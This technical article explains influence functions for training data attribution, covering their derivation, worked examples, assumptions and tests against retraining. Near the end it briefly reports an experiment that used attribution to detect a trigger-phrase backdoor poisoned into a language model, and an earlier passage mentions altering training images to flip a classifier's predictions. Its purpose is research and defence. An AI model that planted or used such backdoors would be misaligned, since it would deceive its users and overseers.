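# Influence functions and the counterfactual effect of removing training data

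## What is an influence estimate, and what is it supposed to predict?

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour to particular examples in its training data. A developer may want to know which pictures led an image classifier to label a dog as a fish. A company that trains on published text may want to know whose articles contributed to an answer, perhaps to pay for them. Influence functions are among the most widely studied tools for doing this. An influence function is a derivative that measures how fast some behaviour of a trained model changes as one training example is given slightly more or less weight. Multiplying this rate by the size of the intended change, usually the complete removal of the example, gives the influence estimate. Researchers disagree about how well the estimate predicts the actual effect of removal, and their disagreement is about the details of the formula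 and the assumptions used to derive it.

### Training again without one example

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. A loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$ when its parameters are $\theta$. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

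$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

The gradient, $\nabla L$, is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes curvature. The higher the curvature in a direction, the faster the training loss rises as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$ in that direction. When the curvature is low, the parameters can move far with almost no increase in training loss.

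Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, framed attribution as a counterfactual, a question about a training run that never happened: how would the model's predictions differ if the training set had lacked this example? Leave-one-out retraining answers it directly. Delete $z$, train again to get new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$, and compare the two models on a test example:

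$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

This difference is the estimand, the quantity that the influence estimate should approximate. A positive value means the model does worse on the test example without $z$, so training on $z$ helped.

Each training example needs its own retraining run, so scoring a set of 50,000 images takes 50,000 runs. For language models, even one extra run is expensive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) puts the cost of pretraining (the long first phase of training, on a large body of text) in the millions of dollars for the models of that year.

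### Deriving the formula

The way around retraining is to turn deletion, which is all or nothing, into a dial. Write $\bar L(\theta)$ for the average training loss, add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the example $z$, and let the optimum respond:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,\bar L(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)\,\big]$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. Since $z$ has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels that weight and removes the example, while setting $\epsilon = +1/n$ adds a second copy.

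At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every value of $\epsilon$ near zero

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Now differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$. The sum changes only because the parameters move, and the rate at which it changes is the Hessian times the rate at which they move. The last term contributes the gradient of $z$, plus a piece multiplied by $\epsilon$ that vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$. What remains is

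$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of the loss at $z$ describes how the example pushes on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian term as the resistance of the other training points. An example can therefore be influential because the model fits it badly, which makes its gradient large, or because it pushes the parameters in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

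Removal means $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted shift in the parameters is $+\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The chain rule carries that shift over to the test loss:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the influence estimate. Any differentiable measurement can replace the test loss. Grosse and Bae's team used the log-probability that a language model gives to a particular completion of a prompt.

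Sign and scale conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang report the derivative for adding weight to a training example, which has the opposite sign to the effect of removing it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) flips the sign, drops the factor $1/n$, and rescales the gradients to unit length, so its score is a cosine similarity between two gradients adjusted for curvature. This score can still rank training examples, but it no longer predicts how much the loss would change.

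### A worked example: the mean of four numbers

Consider a very small model with one parameter $\theta$, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 using the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ for each number $z$. The average loss is smallest when $\theta$ is the mean, 4.

For $z = 10$ the gradient at the optimum is $4 - 10 = -6$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every example, so the Hessian is 1. The derivative of the optimum with respect to $\epsilon$ is therefore $-1 \times (-6) = 6$, and with $\epsilon = -1/4$ the predicted shift is $-1.5$. The influence estimate of the mean after removal is $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$, while the true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

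The estimated change has the right direction but is a quarter too small. Here the exact response is $\hat\theta_\epsilon = 4 + 6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, and the influence estimate follows its tangent at zero, $4 + 6\epsilon$. The curve lies below the tangent on both sides of zero. Adding a second 10 raises the true mean by 1.2 to 5.2, while removing the only 10 lowers it by 2. The estimate is 1.5 in both cases because a first-order approximation predicts equal and opposite changes for adding and removing a point.

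*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares the influence function with the Newton step, a single update of a classical optimization method. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full data set, which includes the curvature contributed by the example being removed, while the Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining data. This difference accounts for the missing half, since the Hessian of the remaining data here is $3/4$, and $1.5$ divided by $3/4$ is exactly 2. The Newton step is always exact for quadratic losses like this one, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for each removal, whereas the influence function reuses one for all of them.

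The chain rule adds another approximation, because it treats the curved test loss as a straight line. Suppose the test example is the number 1. Its loss is 4.5 when the mean is 4 and 0.5 when the mean is 2, so removing the 10 lowers the test loss by 4. The gradient of the test loss at 4 is 3, and $3 \times (-1.5)$ gives a predicted fall of 4.5. The straight-line approximation makes the estimate overstate the fall in loss, even though it understates the change in the parameter.

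For the mean of $n$ numbers, the predicted shift is always $(n-1)/n$ of the real one, so the gap closes quickly as $n$ grows. The prediction is 75% of the real shift with four numbers and 99.9% with a thousand.

### What the derivation assumes

The steps above used four assumptions without much comment.

One assumption is that the training loss has a unique optimum. If many settings of the parameters reach the same lowest loss, then "the model retrained without $z$" could refer to any of them, and $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is not a function we can differentiate. Koh and Liang guarantee uniqueness by assuming that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point.

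The Hessian must also be invertible, because a direction with no curvature would require dividing by zero. The model must have converged, because the derivation sets the average gradient at $\hat\theta$ to zero. If a developer stops training early, the formula ignores the gradient that remains. Finally, the change must be small. A derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ describes an infinitesimal reweighting, but full removal is a finite step of $-1/n$. Even with a million examples, the estimate's accuracy depends on how far the optimum moves and how much the curvature changes along the way.

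Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first three conditions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) confirm in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence estimates for such models closely match the results of retraining. Neural networks usually violate all three conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the loss surfaces of these networks are often flat or negatively curved in some directions, and that developers rarely train them to convergence. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) report in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates are often wrong in deeper networks.

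### Damping and approximate Hessians

To apply the formula to a neural network anyway, practitioners add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which is called damping. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by $1/h$, and damping changes this to $1/(h+\lambda)$. If $h$ is 0.0001, the undamped multiplier is 10,000, and the estimate can depend almost entirely on directions that the data barely determine. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier drops to about 99. A large enough $\lambda$ also turns negative curvature positive. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and Basu and colleagues used 0.001 for a tiny network whose Hessian was singular.

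Damping changes the quantity being estimated. Bae and colleagues show that it amounts to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the training objective, which pulls the new parameters back towards the old ones. Leave-one-out retraining does not include this penalty. In the example of the mean, $\lambda = 1$ would halve the predicted shift, giving a predicted mean of 3.25 instead of 2.5.

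Model size is a separate obstacle. For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries and is too large to store, let alone invert.

One way to avoid building the matrix is to compute only the product of the inverse Hessian with the gradient of the test loss, a single vector that is all the formula needs. Iterative algorithms can approximate this vector through repeated Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Koh and Liang tried conjugate gradients, a standard solver, and a stochastic method that uses random samples of the training data. The stochastic method was much faster, though it can need thousands of iterations on large networks. With the vector computed, scoring a training example takes only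 that example's gradient and a dot product. Most of the method's advantage over retraining comes from reusing the vector for every training example.

For language models of up to 52 billion parameters, Grosse, Bae and colleagues instead replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and then approximated that matrix. Their technique, EK-FAC, treats the layers of the network as independent and approximates each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices. The option that needs the least computation is to ignore curvature. One of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compare does this by setting the Hessian to the identity matrix, so it measures only how similar two gradients are. An influence estimate for a large model therefore relies on several approximations, and a poor match with retraining does not by itself show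 which one is responsible.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

Statisticians had the idea long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace its precursors to work by Richard von Mises in the 1940s and to Louis Jaeckel's "infinitesimal jackknife" of 1972. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the distribution of the data, to judge how robust the estimator is to small disturbances. For the mean, that derivative at an observation $x$ is $x$ minus the mean, which is the 6 in the example above. It grows without limit as $x$ does, which is why one extreme value can badly distort an average.

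Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients of a regression move when one observation is deleted, and gave a closed formula that computes this exactly from the original fit, without $n$ further regressions. In one of Cook's examples, United States employment data from 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most. Deleting 1956, the year with the largest studentized residual (a standard sign of an outlier), moved them much less.

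This early work dealt with small data sets and mostly with linear models. Koh and Liang brought influence functions into mainstream machine learning by showing how to compute them at scale, and they proposed four uses. To understand a model's behaviour, they looked up the training images that influenced its correct classification of a fish and found that some of the most helpful were pictures of dogs. To test how vulnerable a model is to tampering, they chose one of 1,800 training images for each test image and altered it invisibly, which flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images. They also debugged a model that predicted hospital readmissions and was wrong about many children. The training set had only four children, and influence scores showed that each was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Finally, they deliberately flipped 10% of a spam filter's training labels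 and found that checking emails in order of influence uncovered the errors faster than checking those with the highest training loss.

These uses require different kinds of accuracy. Finding mislabelled emails takes only a good ranking, so estimates that are all a quarter too small would work just as well. But to claim that a model would have classified a patient correctly had it never seen those four children is to predict the result of actually retraining it with all four removed at once. Koh and Liang wrote that influence functions measure local changes and depend on the model not changing too much. They left open how to treat larger changes, such as the effect of a whole subpopulation of patients from one hospital.

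## Why might a first-order estimate fail to support a counterfactual claim?

Researchers often present influence functions as a substitute for retraining, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) does, but several authors have given reasons why a derivative might not support a counterfactual claim. Put together, their reasons form an argument:

1. A derivative describes an infinitesimal reweighting of an example. Removing the example is a finite change.
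2. A derivative describes the neighbourhood of one trained model. Retraining may end somewhere else.
3. Scores that simply add up across examples cannot represent redundancy or interaction between them.
4. The behaviour that researchers measure, often the loss on a test example, may not be the behaviour they want to explain.
5. Therefore, an influence estimate does not establish what the model would have done without the example.

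Each of the four premises gives a reason the estimate might differ from the real effect of removal. None of them establishes how large the difference is, so the estimate can still be accurate even if a premise is true.

### Removal is a finite change

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) call the influence function a local estimate in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that it replaces the finite step of removal with first-order approximations. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write that asking about an infinitesimal change in weight "sounds super naive and irrelevant in practice", since nobody wants to make such a change.

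For linear regression, the error from this approximation has an exact formula. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the true effect of removing an example equals the influence estimate divided by $1-h$. The example's leverage, $h$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example's fitted value depends on its own label. In the earlier example of the mean of four numbers, each number has a leverage of $1/4$, so the estimate was a quarter too small.

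The error in a first-order estimate can change the ranking of examples because their leverages differ. The estimate most underestimates the effect of removing the examples with the highest leverage, which are often outliers. Hu and colleagues construct a small regression in which the influence function gives one point the top score, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction more.

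Still, the average leverage in a linear regression is the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples. With 10 coefficients and 10,000 examples, it is 0.001, and a typical estimate is wrong by about a tenth of a percent. In that setting, the first premise is true but matters little except for unusual examples, which are often the ones people are searching for.

### Retraining may end somewhere else

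The standard derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, which the loss of a neural network generally does not. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, prove that the formula still holds without this assumption. Suppose training has stopped at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. For a small enough reweighting, there is exactly one point nearby where the gradient of the reweighted loss is also zero, and the usual formula gives the rate at which that point moves as the weight changes. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point, because it starts again from the initial parameters and the formula does not account for the path it takes.

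An influence estimate can accurately locate a minimum that retraining would not reach. Suppose the training loss is $(\theta^2-1)^2$, which has minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a peak between them at 0. Gradient descent with small steps, started at $-0.01$, settles at $-1$. Now suppose that removing an example subtracts $0.08\,\theta$ from the loss. The second derivative at $-1$ is 8, so the influence estimate puts the new minimum at $-1 + 0.08/8 = -0.99$, and the new loss has a minimum almost exactly there. But the removal also shifts the peak from 0 to about $-0.02$. The starting point is now to the right of the peak, so gradient descent from $-0.01$ ends near $1.01$.

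Both runs in this example start at the same place and follow the same rule, with no randomness, yet a small change in the data sends them to different valleys. Schioppa and colleagues derive a general limit on how far two training runs can drift apart when their losses differ slightly. The limit grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over the run. When they continued training BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image classifier, on slightly altered losses, the drift was exponential even with the order of the data and the other random choices held fixed. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that comparing those predictions with the results of retraining from scratch is a mistake.

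This defence of the influence function gives up the counterfactual claim. Someone who asks what a hospital's model would have predicted had it never seen four particular patients is not asking about a few extra training steps. But drift in the parameters does not by itself make a prediction about behaviour wrong, since two networks can have very different parameters and classify almost every image alike. How much this premise matters therefore has to be tested on outputs, and later experiments have tried to measure which causes account for most of the gap in neural networks.

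### Two copies of the same document

Suppose a language model can answer a question because its training data include a particular fact. Two identical documents, A and B, contain the fact, and either one is enough for the model to learn it. The outcome is 1 if the trained model gives the answer and 0 if it does not.

| Documents in the training set | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
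| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing both takes the behaviour from 1 to 0, so their joint effect is 1. Adding fixed scores for A and B cannot reproduce all three results, because both scores must be 0 to match the single removals but must sum to 1 to match the joint removal.

The zeros in this example are what actual retraining would show, so exact leave-one-out scores fail here just as much as first-order estimates do. Each zero correctly describes what would have happened if that document alone had been missing. It is a mistake to conclude from these zeros that the model depended on neither document.

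Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, treat the value of a training point as a function of which other points are present. If $R(S)$ is the learner's error after training on a set $S$, the value of point $i$ given $S$ is $R(S) - R(S\cup\{i\})$. Leave-one-out measures this value only when all the other points are present. In Bai and Zhi's idealized model, the data fall into groups of interchangeable points, and one member of a group is enough for the learner to handle the whole group. If every group has at least two members, the exact leave-one-out value of every point is zero.

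The same thing happens with real classifiers on toy data. In an example from *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), only three points of a small two-dimensional dataset have non-zero leave-one-out values, and duplicating every point makes all the values zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes a dataset of several clusters in which only the point that is alone in its cluster has a non-zero value.

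The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids the zeros by averaging what each example contributes over every possible order of adding the examples. It assigns A and B half of the joint effect each. The halves sum to the correct total, but each is an incorrect estimate of the effect of removing only one document. Any method that adds up one fixed number per example has this limitation, including linear datamodels, which researchers fit to the results of many retraining runs.

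### Adding the scores of a trained model

In practice, influence functions apply to smooth quantities, so it helps to put a trained model underneath the two documents. Let $\theta$ be the model's score for the answer, which it gives whenever $\theta$ is above 0.5. Each copy of the document contributes a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which pulls the score towards 1, and the rest of the training contributes $\frac{1}{4}\theta^2$, which pulls it towards 0. With $w$ copies, the total loss is smallest at

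$$\theta = \frac{w}{w+0.5}$$

The score is 0.8 with two copies, 0.667 with one and 0 with none. The influence estimate is the slope of this curve at $w=2$, which is 0.08 per copy.

| | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single effects | Actual fall in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one copy | 0.08 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Remove both copies | 0.16 | 0.267 | 0.8 |

The influence estimates predict a score of 0.64 with both documents removed, which is above the threshold, so the model should still give the answer. Adding the exact effects of removing each document alone gives 0.533, which is also above the threshold, but the true score is 0.

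Hu and colleagues have a formula for this in linear regression. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. This is always more than $c$, and it has no upper limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. In the two-document model $h$ is 0.4, and the formula gives 6, which is the ratio of 0.8 to 0.133. They call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which two examples each raise a prediction when removed alone, but removing both raises it less than removing just one of them. Because of these two effects, a procedure that picks the examples with the largest individual effects can miss the most influential pair even when every individual effect is exact.

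The sum of the examples' individual effects is exact when the examples do not overlap. In linear regression, this means their cross-leverage is zero, so the label of one has no effect on the fitted value at the other. Bai and Zhi derive a similar condition in a different way, finding that a point's value does not depend on which other points are present if all the feature vectors are orthogonal to each other.

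Tailor and colleagues object to summing influence scores because the sum discards interactions and over-counts near-duplicates. Heo and colleagues trace the problem to the first-order approximation, which makes the estimated effects additive even though the effects of retraining are not. The sum overstates the joint benefit of adding near-duplicates to a training set, because the second copy contributes little, but it understates the effect of removing them all.

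Heo and colleagues built groups of similar training examples, retrained without each group, and compared the actual changes in test loss with the summed first-order influence scores. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. The rank correlation was strong on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and close to zero on the harder combinations. They then added a second-order term that accounts for the curvature of the test loss and gives each pair of examples an interaction score. This raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

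So at least part of this failure comes from stopping at first order and can be corrected. The correction accounts for curvature in the measured quantity but still assumes that the parameters respond linearly to the data. In the two-document model with $\theta$ itself as the measured quantity, it would change nothing, because all the curvature is in how $\theta$ responds to the number of copies. Correcting for that curvature too is possible in principle, but the version that Heo and colleagues tested was unstable.

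Redundancy also causes problems when people use the scores to choose training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction-following examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest first-order scores gave an average of 57.3 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for choosing at random. Including the interaction term in the scores gave an average of 66.9.

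### The measured behaviour may be the wrong one

Sindlinger and colleagues note that most attribution work, including their own, measures the loss on a test example. The loss is convenient because it is smooth, but many behaviours that people care about are not smooth, because a model either gives an answer or does not. In the two-document model, the yes-or-no behaviour stays at 1 when the weight of a copy changes slightly, so its derivative is zero. Getting a useful gradient therefore requires a smooth substitute for the behaviour.

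Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that researchers rarely check whether the usual proxy captures the behaviour they are studying. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions with written explanations. In 500 of the training examples they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, and in another 500 they replaced the explanation with one from a different question. They then tested whether four gradient-based attribution methods, all related to influence functions, could find the corrupted examples.

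The results depended heavily on what Li and colleagues measured. When they used either the model's raw score for the answer token (its logit) or the margin by which this score exceeds the strongest competing choice, the methods found the wrong answers with an average precision between 0.64 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.1. With the loss on the explanation, average precision was only 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding the swapped explanations, where one method reached 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin.

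The best stand-in also depended on the method. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Li and colleagues searched for mislabelled training images. For the stochastic influence-function method that Koh and Liang used, the margin worked best, the loss did nearly as well, and the logit was clearly worse. For TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities during training, the logit worked best and the loss worst.

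### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Li and colleagues generalize from this to a definition. A claim about influence has three parts: the behaviour $B$ that someone measures, the intervention $\mathcal{P}$ that changes the role of a training example, and the training process $\mathcal{T}$ that turns the intervention into a new model. For a test query $q$ and a training example $k$, the influence is

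$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\big]$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the original model, $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual one, and the expectation averages over any randomness in training. Leave-one-out scores come from removing the example and retraining. An influence function, as researchers usually apply it, combines query loss, an infinitesimal increase in weight, and re-optimization close to the existing model. Comparing the gradients of two examples amounts to asking what a single training step on one of them would do to the other.

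If two sets of scores disagree but share all three parts, at least one of them contains approximation error. If any part differs, the scores estimate different quantities, and both could be perfectly accurate. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch.

Researchers tested the distinction using logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, a model for which they could compute nearly everything accurately. They trained it on 20,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST, changing one part of the definition at a time and comparing the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also ran a smaller check using a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the loss is not convex.

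| Part changed | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and query logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | not reported |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
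| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One training step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The soft margin agrees perfectly with the loss because each is a monotonic function of the other, so they rank examples identically once their signs are aligned. The hard margin compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring other class, and the logit ignores the other classes. On the last row, the single-step ranking has almost nothing in common with the ranking from the inverse Hessian, even in the simple convex model. Dropping the Hessian to save computation therefore also changes what is being estimated.

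The rows for the intervention bear on the first premise. If the training loss is an average over 20,000 images, each image has a weight of 0.00005. An extra weight of 0.00001 is a fifth of an image's normal weight, and an extra weight of 0.1 is 2,000 times it. Small reweightings rank the examples almost exactly as removal does, and the agreement drops substantially only for changes far larger than a removal. For this model, treating removal as an infinitesimal change hardly affects the ranking.

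Even at the smallest extra weight, the two methods agreed on whether the effect was positive or negative for only 78% of the examples. An offset shared by all the examples would produce this pattern, since it can flip the sign of small effects without changing their order. Whatever the cause, a high rank correlation does not show whether removing a given example would help or hurt.

On CIFAR-10, the effects of removal and reweighting had near-zero correlation at both weights in the table. Li and colleagues say this check shows the same qualitative patterns as the convex model, but that is true only of the other rows. They also measured the removal effects by re-optimizing locally rather than by training a new network from scratch. The small network may not have started at a minimum, in which case re-optimizing could move its parameters for reasons unrelated to the removed image. The results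 are a reason for caution about neural networks, but they do not establish why the correlations were near zero.

Li and colleagues then held the definition fixed to measure approximation error. They compared inverse-Hessian scores with the results of re-optimizing the FashionMNIST model after giving an example a finite extra weight, and agreement fell as the weight grew. For a single training step, agreement fell as the step grew when they measured the loss or the hard margin, but it stayed high for the logit, which is a linear function of the parameters in this model.

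Three of the premises fit this framework easily. An infinitesimal change is a different intervention from removal, staying near the old model is a different training process from retraining, and query loss may be the wrong behaviour to measure. Redundancy fits less well because the framework defines interventions one example at a time, whereas redundancy matters when someone estimates a group's effect by adding up its members' effects. Whether any of these gaps is a mismatch or an error depends on the claim. A researcher who says only that a model is sensitive to an example's weight has made no claim about removal. The gaps become errors if the researcher says that the model would have behaved differently without the example, because the estimand is then the effect of removal and retraining.

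### Where a straight line is good enough

The main reply to this argument is that derivatives predict finite changes well wherever the response is nearly linear. Mucsányi and colleagues, who complain about infinitesimal weights, also make this reply. They point out that removing a training point changes its weight by only $-1/n$, which is generally small enough for the linear approximation to stay reasonably accurate.

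In the two-document model, the formula for duplicates implies that the summed influence estimates recover a fraction $1-ch$ of the true effect of removing $c$ copies, where $h$ is the leverage of each copy. With two copies in the data, the estimates recovered 20% of the effect of removing both. With 100 copies, each has a leverage of just under 0.01, and the estimates recover 99% of the effect of removing one copy, 90% for ten, and 0.5% for all 100. The same derivative at the same trained model can therefore be accurate for removing a few copies but useless for removing all of them.

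Evidence from trained models is also mixed. Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on handwritten digits and found that the two nearly matched for logistic regression. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that for a small convolutional network, the points plotted in this comparison fall into two groups that follow the overall trend, but there is little correlation within each group.

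First-order estimates can also support claims about removing a group of examples. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, 500 of 5,000 training examples taught Qwen3-8B to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context, and the attack worked 81% of the time. They ranked the training examples using TracIn with the answer logit and removed the top 10%. The attack then worked 5% of the time, about the same as after removing the 500 poisoned examples. Removing any one of those examples would presumably have changed very little, since 499 others taught the same thing. Ranking by score still identified the right group, but the scores did not predict how much removing it would reduce the attack's success rate.

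A first-order estimate may accurately predict the effect of removing training data, but deriving the estimate does not show that it does. Anyone who makes the counterfactual claim therefore needs separate evidence that the response is close enough to linear. The most direct evidence comes from retraining in a sample of cases and comparing the results with the estimates, using the same behaviour, intervention and training process as the claim. A claim about a group of documents needs to be tested on groups. For example, if removing document A or document B alone has no effect but removing both does, an estimator that always returned zero would pass every leave-one-out test on these documents and still miss the entire effect of removing both.

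## How much error comes from the first-order approximation alone?

Researchers can isolate the first-order error with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an input's features into a probability. With a penalty on large parameters, its training loss has a single lowest point, and every run that converges ends there, whatever the starting point or the order of the data. Retraining without a given set of examples therefore has only one possible result. The model also takes so little compute to train that researchers can retrain it thousands of times. If an influence estimate disagrees with retraining in this setting, the cause is almost entirely the first-order approximation.

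### Removing up to a quarter of the data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) used this setting in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* to test how well summed influence estimates predict the effect of removing large groups of training data. Their main comparison covered five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 |
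| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | Decide whether a text links a chemical to a disease | 24,177 | 328 |

They tried to make the estimates fail. Removing a random sample changes a model little because the remaining data resemble the removed data, so most of their groups consisted of examples that had similar values of one feature, clustered by their features or gradients, belonged to one class, or all pushed the loss on a chosen test example in the same direction. They built about 1,700 groups per dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model once without each group.

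The estimates ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects on the prediction for a test example, the loss on that example, and the total loss on the removed examples (the self-loss). The sizes were much less accurate. The estimates were usually too small, except for groups with a predicted fall in test loss. A straight-line approximation to a curved loss overstates falls, as it did for the mean. Koh and colleagues reduced this part of the error by using the influence function only to estimate the new parameters, then computing the actual test loss at those parameters.

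The predictions also ranked naturally occurring groups well. The CDR labels came from 28 rules, and the predicted effects of removing each rule's examples had a rank correlation of 1 with the actual effects. For MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs that 380 crowdworkers helped to write, the correlation across genres was 0.77 to 0.86. Someone could use such a ranking to decide which contributors mattered most, but deciding how much to pay each of them would also require accurate effect sizes.

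### Removing two numbers from a mean

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows where the underestimation comes from. Removing both 3 and 10 leaves 1 and 2, so the mean falls from 4 to 1.5, a change of $-2.5$. The influence estimates are $-1.5$ for removing the 10, as before, and $+0.25$ for removing the 3, which lies below the mean. They sum to $-1.25$, half the true change.

Each number supplies a quarter of the curvature, so removing two leaves half of it, and the same change in gradient moves the mean twice as far. A joint Newton step accounts for this by dividing the summed first-order estimate, $-1.25$, by $0.5$, which gives $-2.5$. The sum also includes a positive term for the 3, because removing the 3 alone raises the mean. Once the 10 has been removed, though, the mean is 2, and removing the 3 lowers it.

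The same reasoning applies to logistic regression. Let $H$ now be the Hessian of the total training loss, including the penalty, instead of the average; this absorbs the factor $1/n$. For a removed group $S$, let $g_S$ be the sum of its gradients and $H_S$ its contribution to the Hessian. The two predicted parameter shifts are

$$\text{influence: } H^{-1}g_S \qquad\qquad \text{Newton step: } (H-H_S)^{-1}g_S$$

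In a direction where the removed group supplies a fraction $s$ of the curvature, the Newton step is $1/(1-s)$ times as long as the influence estimate. Koh and colleagues found that the Newton step closely matched retraining on most of their datasets, with more error on Diabetes. Most of the influence estimate's error therefore came from ignoring the curvature lost when a group is removed.

If $s$ were the same in every direction and for every group, all the estimates would be too small by the same factor and their ranking would be perfect. But $s$ can differ between directions, and then the actual shift points in a different direction from the predicted one. Koh and colleagues used this in a synthetic dataset of 120 points with 60 features. They picked the pairs of points with the largest change of direction, then constructed a test example for which the influence estimates and the Newton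 steps were almost uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. In another synthetic dataset, they removed only copies of single points. The estimates were always too small, but by such different factors that a group with a low estimate could have a large effect.

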